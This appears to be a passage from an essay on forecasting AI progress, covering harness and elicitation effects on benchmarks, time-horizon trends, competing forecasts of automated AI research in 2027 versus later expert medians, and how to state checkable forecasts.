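Results elsewhere don't suggest that the gap is widening in general. On the Remote Labor Index, the success rate at paid freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. A growing gap is more plausible for work that depends on judgement, because developers can't easily train models on tasks where success is slow to confirm. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction. So it seems wise to assume a roughly constant delay for work with clear results, and to allow for slower growth where people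 disagree about what a good result is.

### Forecasts for different harnesses

The harness can also mislead a forecaster, because evaluators usually put more effort into testing some models on a trend line than others. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models it tested and less on the rest. Progress looks faster than it was if the later models get the extra tuning, and slower if the earlier ones do.

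One remedy is to make separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, as Pimpale and colleagues (2025) did for SWE-bench Verified. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* recounts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on that benchmark with low elicitation and 62.2% with high. Pimpale and colleagues used models' release dates and their ratings in head-to-head comparisons to predict scores for the start of 2026 of 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high.

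The low forecast was much too low. Claude 4 Opus, a model from May 2025, scored 67.6% even in the minimal mini-SWE-agent. The best published scores at the start of 2026 were around 80%, somewhat below the high forecast. So scores at the two levels of elicitation were much closer than expected, probably because the newer models needed less help with this kind of task. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative, because it ignored the gains from letting models use more computing power on each answer.

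Exact scores are even harder to predict when the harness is new. Ndzomga (2026), also cited in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, evaluated 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Predictions of absolute scores got worse when the harness changed, but the models' rank order stayed stable. For example, three models might score 40%, 55% and 70% in an old harness and 60%, 68% and 80% in a new one. A buyer could have used the old scores to choose the best model, but a forecaster predicting when a model would first reach 75% would have waited for a better model, even though the new harness was enough to bring an existing one past that score.

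A forecaster who relies on published research faces a further delay. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 4,766 papers that evaluate language models and found that the typical paper's results were 10.85 points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index at the time of the evaluation. The papers may be accurate about the models they tested and still give an outdated picture of what the best systems can do.

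Even the speed of a trend can depend on what a model is allowed to use. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning (their "chain of thought", or CoT). On 43 benchmarks, models like GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes, and this horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019. These aren't METR's tasks, so the two trends aren't directly comparable. But at that rate, reaching 40 hours would take nearly ten years, and models that can write notes to themselves already have a horizon that long.

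### Whether AI will replace AI researchers in 2027

The most aggressive prominent forecast now comes from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

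Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In their own model, less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup this large by November was below 4%, even with the most aggressive author's assumptions.

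In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that doubling overall progress would require much more than doubling the speed of researchers' work. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If each normally supplies half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Better methods require both researchers' work and experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the speed-up in methods is only the square root of the speed-up in researchers' work, so that work would need to be about nine times as fast. Allowing for other assumptions, and for good ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra suggests that AI may be speeding up researchers' work about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold.

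This is better evidence than a benchmark score alone, because it concerns what AI contributes to a real job. But METR measured the acceleration with an index of benchmark results, and the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central judgement.

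It is even less certain that an AI that makes researchers faster could replace them. Suppose a project used to take a researcher ten days, and AI now does nine days' worth of it in almost no time. The researcher is ten times as fast, but the remaining day may be spent entirely on choosing what to try and deciding what the results mean. An AI that can't do that part would be nearly useless alone. OpenAI said in its September post that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

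Lifland and colleagues try to account for this. Their model includes "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, and a simple extrapolation of it gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027. When they fit the full model to METR's figure, it typically puts AI's taste in September 2026 at the level of a median human researcher. But they inferred that level from the speed of progress rather than testing the AI's taste directly. In the more direct tests by Kinniment and colleagues, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. I find these results hard to reconcile unless the taste needed to improve models is much easier to acquire than the taste needed to test them.

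The other methods in the November forecast give dates from late 2027 to mid-2028. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because several of the methods rely on Anthropic's internal data or its staff's estimates, and an error in those could shift most of the dates together.

### Why others expect a slower change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI capabilities to improve quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they disagree about what the usual evidence shows. Most tests of AI's research ability use tasks with easily verified answers, and they see a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended tasks. In their own first tests, agents had to carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

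That rejection is evidence of a large gap, but a single round of tests can't establish that the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with better models and harnesses, which should help settle the question. If reviewers start accepting the papers within a year, the gap will look more like a constant delay.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organizational change than on AI capability. They describe, for example, a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but badly in hospitals. After such an experience, a hospital may reasonably want to run its own trial of the next tool, however good the published score.

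A panel of outside forecasters gave much later dates than the AI Futures Project. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median *superforecaster*, someone with an unusually good record of predictions, said 2047.

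Different definitions of the milestone don't seem to explain the gap between the two groups' forecasts. Beating top experts at virtually all tasks is, if anything, harder than beating 90th-percentile professionals, although "every occupation" allows fewer exceptions than "virtually all tasks". The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic, so some members might give earlier dates now. That could explain a few years of the difference but probably not twenty. The two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve or how widely its abilities will carry over.

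### If work changes to suit the machine

One could object that unprepared environments matter much less than this worry suggests, because firms will reorganise their work around AI if it becomes valuable, just as households bought dishwasher-safe plates. AI can also build some of its own support, as the AI-written harnesses show. A forecast of AI's effects that ignored both would be too pessimistic.

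For forecasts of impact, the objection is right. Suppose an accounting agent works only with standard electronic invoices, 30% of firms already use them, and a quarter of the remaining firms switch each year. After three years the agent will work at about 70% of firms without having improved. An economist who wants to predict demand for bookkeepers should count this increase. But a forecaster who mistook it for growth in the agent's ability would make bad predictions about handwritten invoices.

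The objection leaves open how long the changes will take. American factories gained little from electric motors until the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations, because owners had to redesign their buildings and methods first. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used this history to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. AI may spread faster, since a firm can install software without altering its buildings, and an agent can write a missing program in an afternoon. But an agent can't give itself permission to read patients' records or persuade two departments to share a budget.

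Kapoor and colleagues use drug development to illustrate how a bottleneck might be removed. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, three for discovery and seven for clinical trials. Even instant discovery would leave seven years of trials. If regulators and companies also found a safe way to run the trials in three years, the total would fall to three. A forecaster therefore has to predict what regulators will do as well as what AI can do.

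AI labs can adapt unusually quickly because they control their own software, employ people who build harnesses, and can measure many of the results. So a lab could automate much of its research years before hospitals or courts make similar use of the same models. Fast progress in labs is therefore compatible with slow change elsewhere, though this doesn't resolve the disagreement about 2027.

Forecasters also have to avoid counting improvements in scaffolding twice. Time horizons have grown partly because scaffolding improved, so a simple extrapolation already assumes that it will keep improving at the same rate. An earlier forecast date is justified only if scaffolding improves faster than that, or if models get a kind of help that the benchmark never included.

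The forecasts discussed here answer different questions:

| Forecast | Question it answers | Help it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon trend | How long a clear software task can an agent finish half the time? | A harness, but no people |
| OpenAI's goal for March 2028 | When will AI be able to work as an AI researcher? | Human supervision |
| Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 | When would a lab choose AI over the best human researchers? | The lab's software and computing power |
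| Forecasting Research Institute's medians | When will AI outperform strong professionals in all non-physical occupations? | Depends on how one reads "outperform" |
| Kapoor and colleagues' view | How fast will AI change society? | Whatever institutions learn to provide |

OpenAI's 2028 goal is easier to reach than it may sound, because a system that needs human supervision can meet it. The AI Futures Project's 2027 milestone involves no human researchers, so comparing only the dates would miss a difference in what is being forecast.

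### How to state a forecast

A useful forecast should let someone check later whether it came true, and for AI this requires four pieces of information:

1. The environment, described by how one would choose the test sites. "A random sample of British firms with 10 to 250 employees" is much better than "bookkeeping".
2. The help, including the harness, computing budget, preparation and minutes of human work.
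3. The success rate, with the standard of success and the person who judges it.
4. The evidence on transfer, especially results from places the developers hadn't seen and any comparison between benchmark and real use at two or more dates.

A forecaster might write, "By the end of 2028, an agent on sale to the public will correctly enter at least 95% of a month's invoices at 50 or more of 100 randomly chosen British firms, as judged by an outside accountant. It may use its vendor's standard harness and $200 of computing, and staff may help it for up to an hour."

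The forecaster can estimate the probability by separating progress from transfer. If there's an 80% chance that agents will reach the necessary benchmark score in time, and a 50% chance that such a score would carry over to these firms, the result is 40%. Evidence on transfer affects the second number. A forecaster who has seen agents succeed at 30 unfamiliar firms might raise it to 80%, while one with only a benchmark score should probably keep it near 50% or lower.

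The same forecaster can then repeat the exercise, this time assuming that each firm first has six months and $10,000 to reorganise its paperwork. If the probability rises from 40% to 70%, the 30-point difference is the forecaster's estimate of how much that preparation matters. A software buyer with messy records should use the 40% estimate. A government planning for the future of bookkeeping should also consider the 70% estimate and how likely firms are to spend the money.
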